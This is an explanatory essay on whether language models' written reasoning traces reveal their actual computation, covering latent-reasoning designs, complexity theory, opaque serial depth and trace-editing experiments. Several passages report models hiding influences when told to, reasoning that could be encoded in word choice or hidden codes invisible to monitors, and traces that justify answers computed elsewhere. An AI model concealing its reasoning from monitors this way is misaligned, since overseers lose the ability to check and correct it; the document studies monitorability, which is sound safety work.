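The whiteboard argument assumes that each pass ends with the choice of a token. The network's last layer produces a vector, a long list of numbers, from which the network computes the probability of each possible next token. Choosing a token discards whatever else the vector held, such as a second promising way to continue. *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) explains how Coconut, a method from Hao and colleagues, avoids this. For part of the reasoning, the model feeds the vector back in where the next token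 would have gone, without choosing a token. Hao and colleagues call this vector a continuous thought, and it could in principle hold several possible next steps at once.

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations (2026)* writes the loop as

$$h_t = F\big(E(x),\, e_{1:t}\big)_{\text{last}}, \qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $E$ turns its tokens into vectors, $e_{1:t}$ are the vectors fed back so far, $F$ is the network and $h_t$ is its output at the last position. The function $g$ either passes this output on unchanged or transforms it in a way the model has learned. After a set number of rounds, $K$, the model goes back to writing tokens. Coconut's training replaces written steps with vectors a stage at a time. A related method, CODI, trains a model to compress its own written reasoning into vectors.

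A model of this kind might answer 204 + 443 with three continuous thoughts followed by 647. Until the answer appears, the visible text is just the question. A newcomer with only that text can't resume after the second thought, because the state now consists of the text and the vectors. This is like an abacus expert doing the whole sum mentally while the frame still shows 47.

However, a newcomer with the weights can start again from the question. According to *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning (2026)*, the model generates its continuous thoughts deterministically, each from the final vector at the previous position, so a rerun should restore them. The KV cache can also be rebuilt, but an ordinary model does this with one pass over the text, whereas $K$ continuous thoughts take $K$ passes, each building on the last. A reader has nothing to check during those passes. These designs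 remove the whiteboard's requirement that every ten seconds of work leave a word behind.

The vectors may not actually carry the calculation. Kshirsagar trained a 14-billion-parameter model to choose chess moves using continuous thoughts, then tested what happened when the vectors were changed or removed. Replacing them with one fixed vector unrelated to the board, or with random noise of matching size, made no detectable difference to how often the model chose a legal move. Removing them did slight harm, but setting them to zero cut the share of legal moves from 61% to 9%. The model seems to have needed something in those positions, but not information about the game. Kshirsagar concludes that training with continuous thoughts had mainly improved the model's weights. This is one model on one task, and other models may use their vectors differently.

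Researchers can also inspect the vectors. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability? (2026)* describes work by Ramjee, who used a probe on a Coconut-style model with planted misbehaviour. The probe detected misaligned reasoning even when the output looked acceptable. This recovers some of the information a reader has lost, but a probe can find only the kinds of reasoning it was trained to detect.

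Recurrent-depth models, also called looped transformers, send vectors back through some or all of their layers before choosing each token. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, define the effective depth of a model that runs all its $L$ layers $T$ times as $L_{\text{eff}} = LT$. ByteDance's Ouro-2.6B-Thinking has 48 layers and normally runs them four times, so its effective depth is 192.

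After its last loop, a recurrent-depth model outputs a token as any other language model does. It passes nothing to later positions beyond what an ordinary transformer does, so the rule $S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$ still holds and the text is still sufficient. The loops let $M$ do more for each token, as if, with four loops, the person at the whiteboard had forty seconds for each word instead of ten.

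Wang and colleagues tested whether extra loops make a trace less informative. They gave the Ouro models questions with a user's correct guess and told the models to hide what had influenced them. They then scored how well the traces revealed reliance on the guess. For the smaller model on logic problems, the score fell from 77.9% with four loops to 41.8% with eight. It also fell on science and engineering questions, but showed no steady decline on five other tasks. Accuracy stayed about the same on most tasks, so the drop isn't simply due to the model performing worse at an unusual depth. But Wang and colleagues found no evidence that looped models were harder to monitor in general than ordinary ones of similar size or depth.

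### What the leading models use

Among the leading models of late 2026, the one publicly linked to such a design is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In early September the news outlet *The Information* cited an anonymous source who said that Astra used recurrent depth. As Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, recounts, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, didn't deny it, but wrote that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". OpenAI researchers also said that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, according to Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*

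Outsiders were still hedging three months later, on 5 December, when draganover (2026) called Astra "reportedly" a looped transformer in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. If the report is right, the design is much milder than Coconut's. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* describes the recurrence as running through the layers for each token, with no hidden state that builds up over a whole trace. Astra's text would then still be sufficient in the sense Levy and colleagues describe.

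The lack of similar reports about other models is weak evidence, since outsiders depend on developers or leaks for such details. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wants companies to disclose enough about their architectures for outside scientists to judge whether a model could do much more complex reasoning without writing it down. It suggests reporting "opaque serial depth", a measure from Google DeepMind that it uses as a proxy for how much step-by-step work a model can do without writing out the steps.

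A model can also learn to do more in each pass without looping. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reasoning without a trace improves as the base model, the version before reinforcement learning, gets better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes improve it too. According to Kahn, Pachocki had already said in September that monitoring traces might become harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture.

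## What complexity theory says about when steps must be written down

Whether a calculation fits into one forward pass depends more on how much of the work must be done in sequence than on the total amount of work. Llama-3-8B does most of its billions of multiplications in parallel.

Within a layer, the network processes all the tokens at once, and each position can use what the layer below computed there and at earlier positions. A result from layer 10 can feed into layer 11 but not back into layer 9. A longer question adds positions, but the number of layers stays at 32.

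Many calculations still fit. Adding eight numbers one after another takes seven additions. Adding them in pairs, then adding the four results in pairs, then adding the last two takes the same seven additions but only three parallel rounds. In general, *n* numbers need about log₂ *n* rounds, so a thousand numbers need ten.

Complexity theorists study such limits using circuits, in which simple gates like AND, OR and NOT pass their outputs to other gates. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Depth corresponds to the time a calculation would take with unlimited helpers working at once.

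TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a depth that stays fixed however long the input gets. The number of gates may grow, but no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The circuits may use MAJORITY gates, which check whether most of their inputs are 1. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) build on their earlier proof that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, can solve only problems in TC⁰ when they answer without intermediate steps. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results still tend to place such models in TC⁰.

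TC⁰ includes multiplying and dividing long numbers and adding up long lists of them, so the theory does not require a model to write down the intermediate sum 604 when it adds 204 and 443 to get 647.

### Rearranging five cups

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, use a problem that probably lies outside TC⁰: applying a long list of rearrangements to five objects. Imagine five cups in a row, labelled A to E. The instruction 23451 gives the new order by old position, so the second cup moves to first place, the third to second, and the first goes to the end. The instruction 21345 swaps the first two cups. Starting from ABCDE, the list 23451, 21345, 23451, 21345 gives:

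> BCDEA
> CBDEA
> BDEAC
> DBEAC

Cup D ends up first. The order of the instructions matters, because if each swap came before its rotation, A would end up first.

A model that writes these lines needs only the latest arrangement and the next instruction at each step. The written arrangement serves the same purpose as the beads on an abacus, and the work per step does not grow with the length of the list.

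A model that answers immediately has to combine the instructions within its layers, but it can combine them in pairs instead of one at a time. The first two instructions combine into 32451, and so do the last two. Combining those results gives 42513, which turns ABCDE into DBEAC directly. Pairing reduces 1,024 instructions to one in ten rounds, and each doubling of the list adds a round. A network with a fixed number of layers will therefore run out of layers if the list is long enough, unless there is a faster method.

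Complexity theorists generally believe that no such shortcut exists. The problem belongs to NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve in depth proportional to log *n*. As Li and colleagues recount, Barrington proved in 1986 that tracking five objects through a series of rearrangements is as hard as any problem in NC¹. A fixed-depth solution would therefore make TC⁰ and NC¹ the same class, disproving a standard conjecture.

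Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on the problem. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, no better than guessing a number from one to five. Models that wrote out the partial arrangements did well. A third set of models was trained to predict the same partial arrangements but couldn't write them down and read them back. These models did not do well, so the extra information in the training data was evidently not enough by itself.

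### How many steps are enough

Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how a transformer's computational power grows with the number of tokens it may write before answering. In this table, *n* is the input length.

| Written steps | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Only problems that need very little memory, enough for a few counters (the class L) |
| Proportional to *n* | Everything a finite-state machine can solve, but nothing that needs memory growing faster than *n* |
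| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time (the class P) |

A finite-state machine reads its input once and stores only which of a fixed number of states it is in. It needs 120 states to track the five cups, one for each possible order. Merrill and Sabharwal proved the positive results by showing how a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, the idealised version of Turing's clerk with a paper tape. Each written token advances the machine by one step.

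A very short trace adds little computational power. Ten yes-or-no tokens allow only 1,024 different traces, and a circuit can try all of them in parallel and keep the consistent one. Li and colleagues use this argument to show that their idealised transformer stays in the same complexity class with about log *n* steps as with none.

Both sets of theorems concern idealised networks. Merrill and Sabharwal let numerical precision grow slowly with the length of the text. Their positive results also assume a simplified form of attention, the mechanism that draws on other positions, and slight changes to the standard design. Li and colleagues keep the precision fixed and round after every addition, as real hardware does. Under these rules, a model without written steps cannot determine whether a sufficiently long string of bits has an odd number of ones. With *T* written steps, it can simulate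 any circuit of *T* gates. Each step computes one gate and writes down its value, while the vectors that mark each token's position encode the circuit's wiring. This construction allows a different network for each input length, unlike any company's model.

### What has to pass through the text

The negative results matter more for traces than the positive ones because a limit on depth applies to whatever weights training produces. A positive result shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may never find them. If a problem needs more sequential work than one pass can do, and a model still solves it reliably, the model must have used the text to carry some intermediate result.

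That result doesn't have to be readable. In the construction by Li and colleagues, the trace is a row of gate values, which a reader would see only as zeros and ones. The result can also be small. Recording which of 120 possible orders the cups are in takes seven bits, which a model could in principle hide in its choice of words. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) accept that transformers can support hidden codes that no monitor could detect, and they expect that training a model to use one would eventually work.

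The theorems also don't establish whether a model must write down steps to answer a particular question, because they describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. A list of 1,024 rearrangements can be combined in ten rounds of pairing, and Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, so theory doesn't rule out an immediate answer. Boman adds that such results depend on assumptions about precision and attention, and that a model's theoretical capacity doesn't establish what it has learned.

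### Measuring how much can stay unwritten

To get a number for real models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation between one interpretable point and the next. In an ordinary language model, the interpretable points are the tokens. They count length in simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. For example, a network unit with four inputs has a depth of four. It multiplies each input by a weight, all in parallel, then adds the products in pairs, adds the two sums and applies a final function. Each of these four steps adds one to the depth.

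Many circuits can compute the same function *f*, so the definition takes the shallowest:

$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \text{Length}(P)$$

Here *C* is any circuit of limited size that computes *f*, and *P* is any path through *C*. The size limit excludes a table of every possible question and answer, which could be shallower than the network. Finding the minimum depth is probably intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the depth of one known circuit, which gives an upper bound.

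For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bounds range from 4,490 for the smallest model examined to 11,662 for the largest. The length of the text has little effect on the bound, which for the largest model is 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens. Even 131,072 tokens add only 340.

Redwood Research has refined the measure and gives an approximate formula for standard designs:

$$L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17\big)$$

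where *L* is the number of layers, *d* the length of the vectors that pass between them and *S* the number of tokens. For Llama-3-8B, with 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a text of 8,192 tokens, this gives 32 × 78 = 2,496. However many billions of operations a pass involves, then, only about 2,500 have to follow one another.

Redwood Research found no open model that reasons in text with a depth above 17,000, and found that depth has grown only slowly in recent years. Feeding vectors ("continuous thoughts") back into the model instead of tokens would increase depth quickly, because each pass would add its depth to that of the passes before it. A model like Llama-3-8B with a hundred continuous thoughts would have a depth of about 250,000.

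The depth calculated for a model can depend heavily on whether its intermediate states count as interpretable. Google's DiffusionGemma produces many tokens at once and revises them over up to 48 rounds, though it usually stops after 12 to 16. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at 1.1 times that of a comparable ordinary model if the intermediate states are interpretable. If they aren't, that depth is multiplied by roughly the number of rounds.

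Redwood Research counts tokens as interpretable if the model first learned them by imitating human text and other media, and if nobody has since added new kinds of output or modified the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data. This definition lets a company calculate the depth before training starts, but it still counts a trace as interpretable when reinforcement learning has made it illegible. The measure therefore limits only how much a model can do without writing anything, and a model could do more than that while writing text no person understands.

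Depth is also a crude measure of reasoning. Redwood Research considers DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high figure a flaw in its own definition of depth, because the figure comes from long chains of operations that involve very little computation.

### Need and tendency

Brown-Cohen and colleagues developed their measure to formalize an argument by Korbak and colleagues in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which distinguishes the need to write reasoning down from the tendency to do so. Writing is necessary for a sufficiently long chain of reasoning because, in an ordinary transformer, only the text can carry a result from the upper layers back to the lower ones. Models also tend to write out reasoning they could have completed without writing anything.

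How much a reader can infer from a trace depends on whether the model needs to write down its steps or only tends to. The need comes from the architecture, so ordinary training can't remove it, although a redesign with continuous thoughts can. The tendency comes from training, and further training can weaken it. When a model adds 204 and 443 in writing, it may be doing so only because of its training.

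Even on a hard problem, a model needs to write down only some of its work. It might have to write down one arrangement of the cups halfway through a long list, and could surround it with pages of text it didn't need.

### Rows of dots

Researchers can test how far a model gets without useful text by giving it useless text, called filler tokens. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) cites early results in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on common tests when a row of filler dots preceded the answer.

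Pfau and colleagues then showed that a transformer can learn to use the dots. In one of their tasks, a model must determine whether any three items in a list add up to zero, digit by digit without carrying. For 01, 10, 73 and 27 the answer is yes, because 10, 73 and 27 give 00. A model can solve this in writing by listing the sum of each of the six pairs and checking whether adding a third item to any of them gives zero.

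Six dots can do the same job. At each dot, one layer can compute the sum of one pair, and the next layer can check whether any item cancels it. The final position then checks whether there was a match at any dot. On lists of up to 12 items, a four-layer model learned to answer perfectly with dots, while models without them did worse as the lists grew.

But the model had difficulty learning this. It also had to train on written solutions that split the problem into independent pairs. Solutions in which later steps depended on earlier results, as in most human reasoning, didn't teach it to use the dots.

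The dots add room for parallel work but no depth. Whatever the network computes in its top layer for one dot, the next token is another dot, so the result never gets back to the bottom layer. A model with a polynomial number of dots therefore still has a fixed-depth circuit and stays inside TC⁰. For the five cups, dots could give a model more places to combine pairs, but not the extra round that a doubled list requires. A written arrangement provides that round because it carries a result from the top layer into the bottom layer on the next pass.

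### What current models do without a trace

Larger models have since begun to benefit from filler without special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) made models answer mathematics problems immediately. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models at the time, solved 45% of 907 fairly easy competition problems. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 to the prompt raised this to 51%, and repeating the question helped just as much. Given five copies of the question, for example, the model correctly answered that there are 105 ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. With up to 12,000 tokens of written reasoning, it solved about 91% of the problems.

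The benefit varied between models. On generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations, counting to 100 raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 47% to 59%. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 showed no clear gain. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 53% to 32% with counting, but rose to 68% when the prompt repeated the problem. Greenblatt acknowledges that filler and repeats may help only with arithmetic, including arithmetic inside word problems.

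*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found that DeepSeek V3 did benefit from dots. In one task, the model has to find 3*da* − 79 from equations such as *ab* = 51 and *da* = 2*ab* − 21. Dots raised its accuracy on these problems from 31% to 61%.

The chains are short, and the model already solved nearly a third of them without dots, so at least some fit within a single pass even though each value depends on the one before. Brauer and colleagues also looked at the model's internal activity. With dots, the intermediate values formed in the same order through the layers as without them, but spread over more positions. When the model wrote its working, each value appeared internally just before the model wrote it. The dots seem to have helped the model make better use of the layers it had.

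Filler can also fail where theory would allow it to work. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) had two small Qwen models archive files without touching any that were locked. The models occasionally received notice that a file's lock had changed, but weren't told whether the file was now locked. Without reasoning, 23% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file hit a locked one, compared with about 2% when it reasoned first. In a further test on saved episodes, replacing each token of its reasoning with a dot didn't reproduce the benefit.

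An episode in the main test had at most three such notices, too few to need more layers than the model has. The theorems therefore can't explain why the model needed to write. A trained model may depend on written steps even for problems well within the capacity of its layers, because it hasn't learned to solve them there.

This practical boundary moves as models improve. On Greenblatt's arithmetic problems, with neither a trace nor filler, GPT-3.5 solved 7%, GPT-4 11%, GPT-5.2 25% and Gemini 3 Pro 53%. Companies don't publish the depth of these models, but depth has grown slowly in open models, so much of the gain probably came from doing more with each pass. Training can also teach a model to do several written steps in one pass, and Redwood Research points out that this leaves opaque serial depth unchanged. A newer model may therefore solve in a single pass a problem that its predecessor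 could solve only in writing, even if both write out the same steps.

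## Experiments that change the written steps

Researchers can test whether a language model uses a step of its trace by altering that step, much as moving a bead can show whether an abacus operator is working from the frame. If the answer changes to match the edit, the model used the step. An unchanged answer is much harder to interpret, because the model may have worked from the question or another part of the trace.

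### Cutting, altering and rewording a trace

Later experiments mostly follow a pattern set by Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions from eight collections, including school science, logic and algebra. For each question, they collected 100 traces, averaging four sentences each, and then changed them in several ways.

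In one test, researchers cut the trace off after each sentence in turn and asked the model for its answer at once. On algebra word problems, the full trace changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it changed the answer less than 10% of the time. The model got 96% of the easiest science questions right with or without a trace.

In another test, a second model rewrote one sentence of the trace to include a mistake, and the first model continued from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2% of the population. When the second model changed 24% to 20%, the first model calculated 6%, which was not among the choices, and picked 4.67%. It had followed the mistake, since the correct choice was slightly nearer to 6% than the one it picked.

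Lanham and colleagues scored each collection of questions from 0, if the mistake never changed the answer, to 1, if it always did. Algebra scored 0.52 and the easiest science questions 0.07. How much the answers depended on the trace did not correspond to how much the trace improved accuracy. Logic questions had the second-highest score, 0.31, although writing steps raised accuracy on them only from 42% to 43%.

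A third test checked whether the model's traces relied on a code that only it could use, rather than on the shared meaning of the words. Another model reworded the beginning of each trace without seeing the question, and the first model continued from the new wording. If the first model had relied on such a code, the rewording should have destroyed it and lowered accuracy. Accuracy hardly changed, so this model was probably not using one.

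Larger models depended less on their traces. On seven of the eight collections, writing a trace changed the answers of a model with 13 billion weights more often than those of the one with 175 billion. Lanham and colleagues also tested sums of two to sixteen numbers, and found that the answer was more often the same with and without a trace when the model was larger or the sum was easier. We would expect this if models rely on writing mainly for work they can't do in a single pass.

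Cutting a trace short can make its later steps look less important than they were. A model stopped at "604 + 40 = 644" can still answer 647, because it can add the last 3 within its layers. But it might still have used a written "644 + 3" if the trace had continued.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured how probable recent reasoning models made each possible answer after each step of the trace. Typically the model switched between guesses and then settled on one answer, often in a single step and well before the trace ended. The remaining steps did not change that answer's probability. Stopping once the model had settled shortened traces by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy.

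The answer may still have depended on the steps before that point. Some of the later steps may have been checks, which leave the answer unchanged when they find no mistake. But a reader can't tell from the text where the answer became fixed, and may assume that the last third of a trace decided it.

### Altering one number in an addition

With addition, researchers can predict exactly what an edit to the written steps should do. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI reasoning model with public weights, on three-digit sums such as 204 + 443. They chose a task the model might manage without written steps, so that it could either use its trace or ignore it.

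On its own, the model usually split the second number into hundreds, tens and ones and added them in turn. Kang and colleagues turned this into a fixed text and made 256 versions that differed only in their numbers. The version for 111 + 435 adds 400 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, then 5 to get 546, and then gives the total twice.

They then changed a number and looked at what the model wrote next. In the middle addition, for example, "511 + 30" became "611 + 30". The model should continue with 641 if it works from the written number, and with 541 if it has the right value from elsewhere.

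Averaged over five steps, the model followed the altered number 39.3% of the time, but in the middle addition it did so only 21.1% of the time. When the model first states the total, it only has to copy the number just before it. When that number was wrong, the model copied it about half the time and otherwise wrote the original total. Kang and colleagues conclude that in at least half of these cases the model already had its answer independently of the trace.

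A further test in their appendix complicates this conclusion. The number 511 appears twice in the text, as the result of the first addition and again at the start of the second. Kang and colleagues altered each copy separately and then both together:

| Altered number | How often the next result followed |
|---|---|
| First 511 only | 9.4% |
| Second 511 only | 21.1% |
| Both | 100% |

Changing both copies put a false statement in the trace, 111 + 400 = 611. The model continued with 641 every time, although it could have found the right value from the question. Similarly, altering only the second statement of the total never changed the model's final answer to the user, but altering both changed it 99.2% of the time.

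A simple rule roughly reproduces these results. Let *a* and *b* be the two written copies, and let *q* be the value that the model can work out from the question. The number it uses next is

$$y = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } a = b \\ q & \text{if } a \neq b \end{cases}$$

In an unedited trace, *a*, *b* and *q* are all 511, and a model with this rule takes its number from the text. If a researcher changes only one of the two copies, the model switches to *q* and the edit has no effect. A researcher who changed one number at a time would therefore conclude that the model ignores its trace, even though it uses the trace when nobody has edited it.

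GPT-OSS-20B didn't always fit this rule, since it sometimes followed a single altered copy. Kang and colleagues also looked at the probabilities behind its choices and found that it often gave weight to both the original number and the altered one. They infer that most steps are partly a calculation the model uses and partly a justification of a number it has from elsewhere. With other instructions, or with a small model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, most steps were almost entirely one or the other.

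### What the model writes after the edit

Kang and colleagues also let GPT-OSS-20B continue freely after an altered step. With 256 sums and 12 places to make the change, this gave 3,072 continuations. Two people sorted 60 of them into four kinds, and then another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, sorted all 3,072.

| Kind of continuation | Example | People | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction: the model points out the mistake and fixes it | After 112 + 100 = 812, it questions the result and writes 212 | 73.3% | 66.6% |
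| Follow-through: the mistake carries through to the answer | For 252 + 175, an altered 822 leads to 827 | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Recovery: an extra step absorbs the mistake | For 252 + 175, an altered 500 leads to 252 + 500 − 325 | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Override: the steps lead to a wrong total, but the model states the right one | For 148 + 753, the steps reach 601 and the model gives 901 | 13.3% | 6.0% |

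The 60 hand-sorted continuations came from only five sums, so the judge's figures better show how common each kind is. The judge sorted 57 of the 60 the same way as the two people did, but only after the researchers had adjusted its instructions to reach that level of agreement.

Recovery and override are hard to explain unless the model got the right total from somewhere other than the altered steps. To write 252 + 500 − 325, it must already have had the total, 427. The step is valid arithmetic, but nobody would add 175 that way without knowing the total first.

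When a model corrects a step such as 112 + 100 = 812, the correction doesn't show how the model detected the error. It may have redone the addition, or it may have already computed the final total and detected that 812 can't lead to it. In both cases the text contains the same correction, and it looks faithful.

This also exposes a weakness in Lanham and colleagues' test with inserted mistakes, which treats an unchanged answer as a sign that the model ignored its trace. A model that notices the mistake, corrects it in writing and continues from the corrected number will also give the original answer, and its trace may accurately record how it got there. As Kang and colleagues point out, even a correct interpretation of what the model writes after the mistake wouldn't establish how it would have calculated without the mistake.

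### When the test changes the calculation

Kang and colleagues suspected that GPT-OSS-20B relied on its written numbers in ordinary runs but stopped when one of them looked wrong. To test this on the middle addition, they left the 511 in the text and used patching to replace the network's internal activity at that position, one layer at a time, with activity from a run that had a different number there.

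If the early layers check the number against the rest of the text, a change made after that check should affect the output. The results fit this. When the researchers made the change between layers 5 and 19, the model mostly used the new number. When they made it earlier, the model mostly used the original, as it did with edited text. It also used the original when they made the change later, presumably because it had already computed its next token.

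In a second experiment, Kang and colleagues recorded the model's attention patterns, meaning how strongly each position in the text drew on earlier ones, in 20 separate, unedited sums. They then forced the model to use these patterns while it processed the 256 edited traces, so that it could not reduce its attention to the altered number.

The model now followed the altered number 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when its attention was free to adjust. Forcing any attention pattern on a network might disrupt it, so the researchers repeated the procedure with patterns from 20 edited sums, and the model followed the altered number only 14.7% of the time. The difference must therefore come from how attention is distributed when a trace is intact.

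They conclude that the edit changes the mechanism it is supposed to measure. The same thing could happen with an abacus. Suppose an operator who is relying entirely on the frame has reached 77, and someone pushes up a bead to make 78. The operator remembers that the ones column still held the 7 from 47, realises that the frame is wrong, works the sum out again from the question and finishes with 85. A tester who saw only the 85 would conclude that the operator had never relied on the beads, when in fact the operator stopped using them because of the extra bead.

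To find the discrepancy, the operator in this example has to remember the sum, because the frame holds only one copy of each number. A language model can find it by reading the trace, which still contains the question and earlier copies of the numbers. This extra information makes a trace a fuller record than an abacus, but it also makes the trace harder to test by changing only one part.

The 73.3% figure was measured with the model's attention fixed from outside, which doesn't happen in an ordinary run, so it isn't the model's true rate of reliance on its text. The effect also varied by step. At the first statement of the total, where the model had many sources for the original number, imposing the unedited patterns made it follow the altered number less often than before. At the first addition, patterns from edited sums disrupted the model's output, and it tended to write random numbers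 that resembled the original result or the altered one. The evidence for a change of mechanism is strong for the middle addition and less clear elsewhere.

Researchers who study the insides of networks already knew of a similar problem, called self-repair. As Kang and colleagues recount, disabling one component of a model can cause others to take over its job, so the output barely changes and the disabled component looks unimportant. Conversely, changing a part of the internal activity that the model doesn't normally use can open a dormant path and change the output.

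### Deleting one sentence at a time

Redundancy matters most for studies that remove single steps and treat an unchanged answer as evidence that the steps did not contribute to it. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, did this with 16 models, including commercial ones whose weights are secret. They split each trace into sentences, removed one, and asked the model to answer again given the question and the remaining sentences.

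Their leading example is Claude Opus 4.6, which answered 486 medical questions with 93.4% accuracy. Removing a sentence changed its answer 1.7% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty also showed the model one sentence at a time without the others, and 88.9% of the sentences led back to the same answer. They combine the two measures as

$$\text{score} = N\,(1 - R)$$

where *N* is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer and *R* is the share that lead to the same answer on their own. For Claude this gives 0.017 × 0.111, or about 0.002 out of a possible 1. They call such reasoning "decorative".

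The score would be low even for a model that had worked through every line. In one of Basu and Chakraborty's traces, an early sentence reports a high count of a type of white blood cell, and a later one names the most likely diagnosis. If someone deletes the blood count, the model can still read the diagnosis and match it to one of the choices. Basu and Chakraborty filter out sentences of fewer than 15 characters, which would remove a bare "Answer: B", but they don't mention removing longer sentences that state the conclusion.

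They do consider the objection that models may have several routes to an answer. They reason that if a model has *k* independent routes, removing one step can disrupt at most 1/*k* of them, so *N* should be no more than 1/*k*. *N* was 0.1% when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judged whether film reviews were positive. They infer that the model would need at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd, and conclude that redundancy can't be the explanation.

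But the inequality sets an upper limit on the number of routes, not a lower one. If *N* ≤ 1/*k*, then *k* ≤ 1/*N*, so a value of 0.1% means that the model has at most 1,000 routes. Two are enough to explain the result. If either route leads to the answer by itself, removing any single step leaves one of them intact, and *N* is zero. GPT-OSS-20B's two copies of 511 came close to this arrangement.

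A model can depend on its trace without depending much on any one sentence in it. In Basu and Chakraborty's tests on school mathematics problems, writing steps raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3.2 by 55 percentage points, but deleting a single sentence changed its answer about 4% of the time. They call this "scaffolding" and take it to mean that the structure of the trace helps but its content doesn't. It could equally mean that each result carries over into later sentences, so deleting one sentence doesn't remove it.

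The study also reports much greater dependence in some models, above all OpenAI's o4-mini, and attributes this to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. For film reviews, removing a sentence of its reasoning changed o4-mini's answer 88% of the time, and a single sentence on its own led to the original answer only 1.6% of the time. The second figure is implausibly low, because the model could see the review and had only two labels to choose from, so guessing would have matched the original answer about half the time. Many replies probably contained no answer that the scoring program could read, which would have lowered the second figure and inflated the first.

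Corrupting a step avoids some of these problems, because it puts false information into the trace instead of leaving a gap. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) did this with three models of 7 to 9 billion weights in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. In a mathematics problem, for example, they changed "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32". They then removed all the later steps and any stated conclusion.

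Instead of checking only whether the answer changed, Ye and colleagues measured the model's margin *m*, the lead of the correct answer over the best wrong one in the network's output. Their measure is the percentage of that lead that the corruption removes:

$$100 \times \frac{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{|m_{\text{original}}|}$$

A value of 100 means that the lead has gone, and a negative value means that it has grown. The averages were:

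| Model | School mathematics | Logic with invented words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 96.1 | 84.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 61.5 | −52.5 |

All three models depended heavily on their traces in mathematics. The same kind of edit had very different effects on the logic problems, which use rules such as "every wumpus is a zumpus". Gemma answered 99% of these problems correctly but became more confident of the right answer when its trace was corrupted and cut short. Ye and colleagues think that Gemma had already worked out the answer and that the written reasoning was a distraction.

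They also describe a "reasoning horizon" 70–85% of the way through a trace, beyond which steps contribute little. But in their own results, the most influential step came anywhere from 62.5% of the way through to the last step. The design also makes the position of a step hard to interpret. As Ye and colleagues acknowledge, a small effect could mean that the model didn't rely on the corrupted step, or that the earlier steps were already enough.

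### Steps that the model has to use

An edit is easier to interpret when the model can't readily get the right value from elsewhere. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on problems of this kind, including long multiplication. The model was almost always right when it wrote out the steps, but without them it had difficulty multiplying two three-digit numbers and failed completely on longer ones.

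To compute 8,493 × 7, the model works from right to left in its trace. It multiplies 3 by 7, writes 1 and carries 2, then multiplies 9 by 7 and adds the carried 2 to get 65. When Zhu and colleagues changed the carry from 2 to 4, the model used the 4 and produced 59,471 instead of 59,451, as the altered carry implies. They compare the written numbers to variables in a computer program, which store values for later steps.

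Zhu and colleagues removed words such as "carry" and "digit" from the training traces, and the model did about as well as before. They also trained a version that stored intermediate results as vectors, in a fixed code with ten positions for each digit. Its accuracy on multiplication was almost the same. The model needed to store its intermediate results, but it didn't have to write them as ordinary digits.

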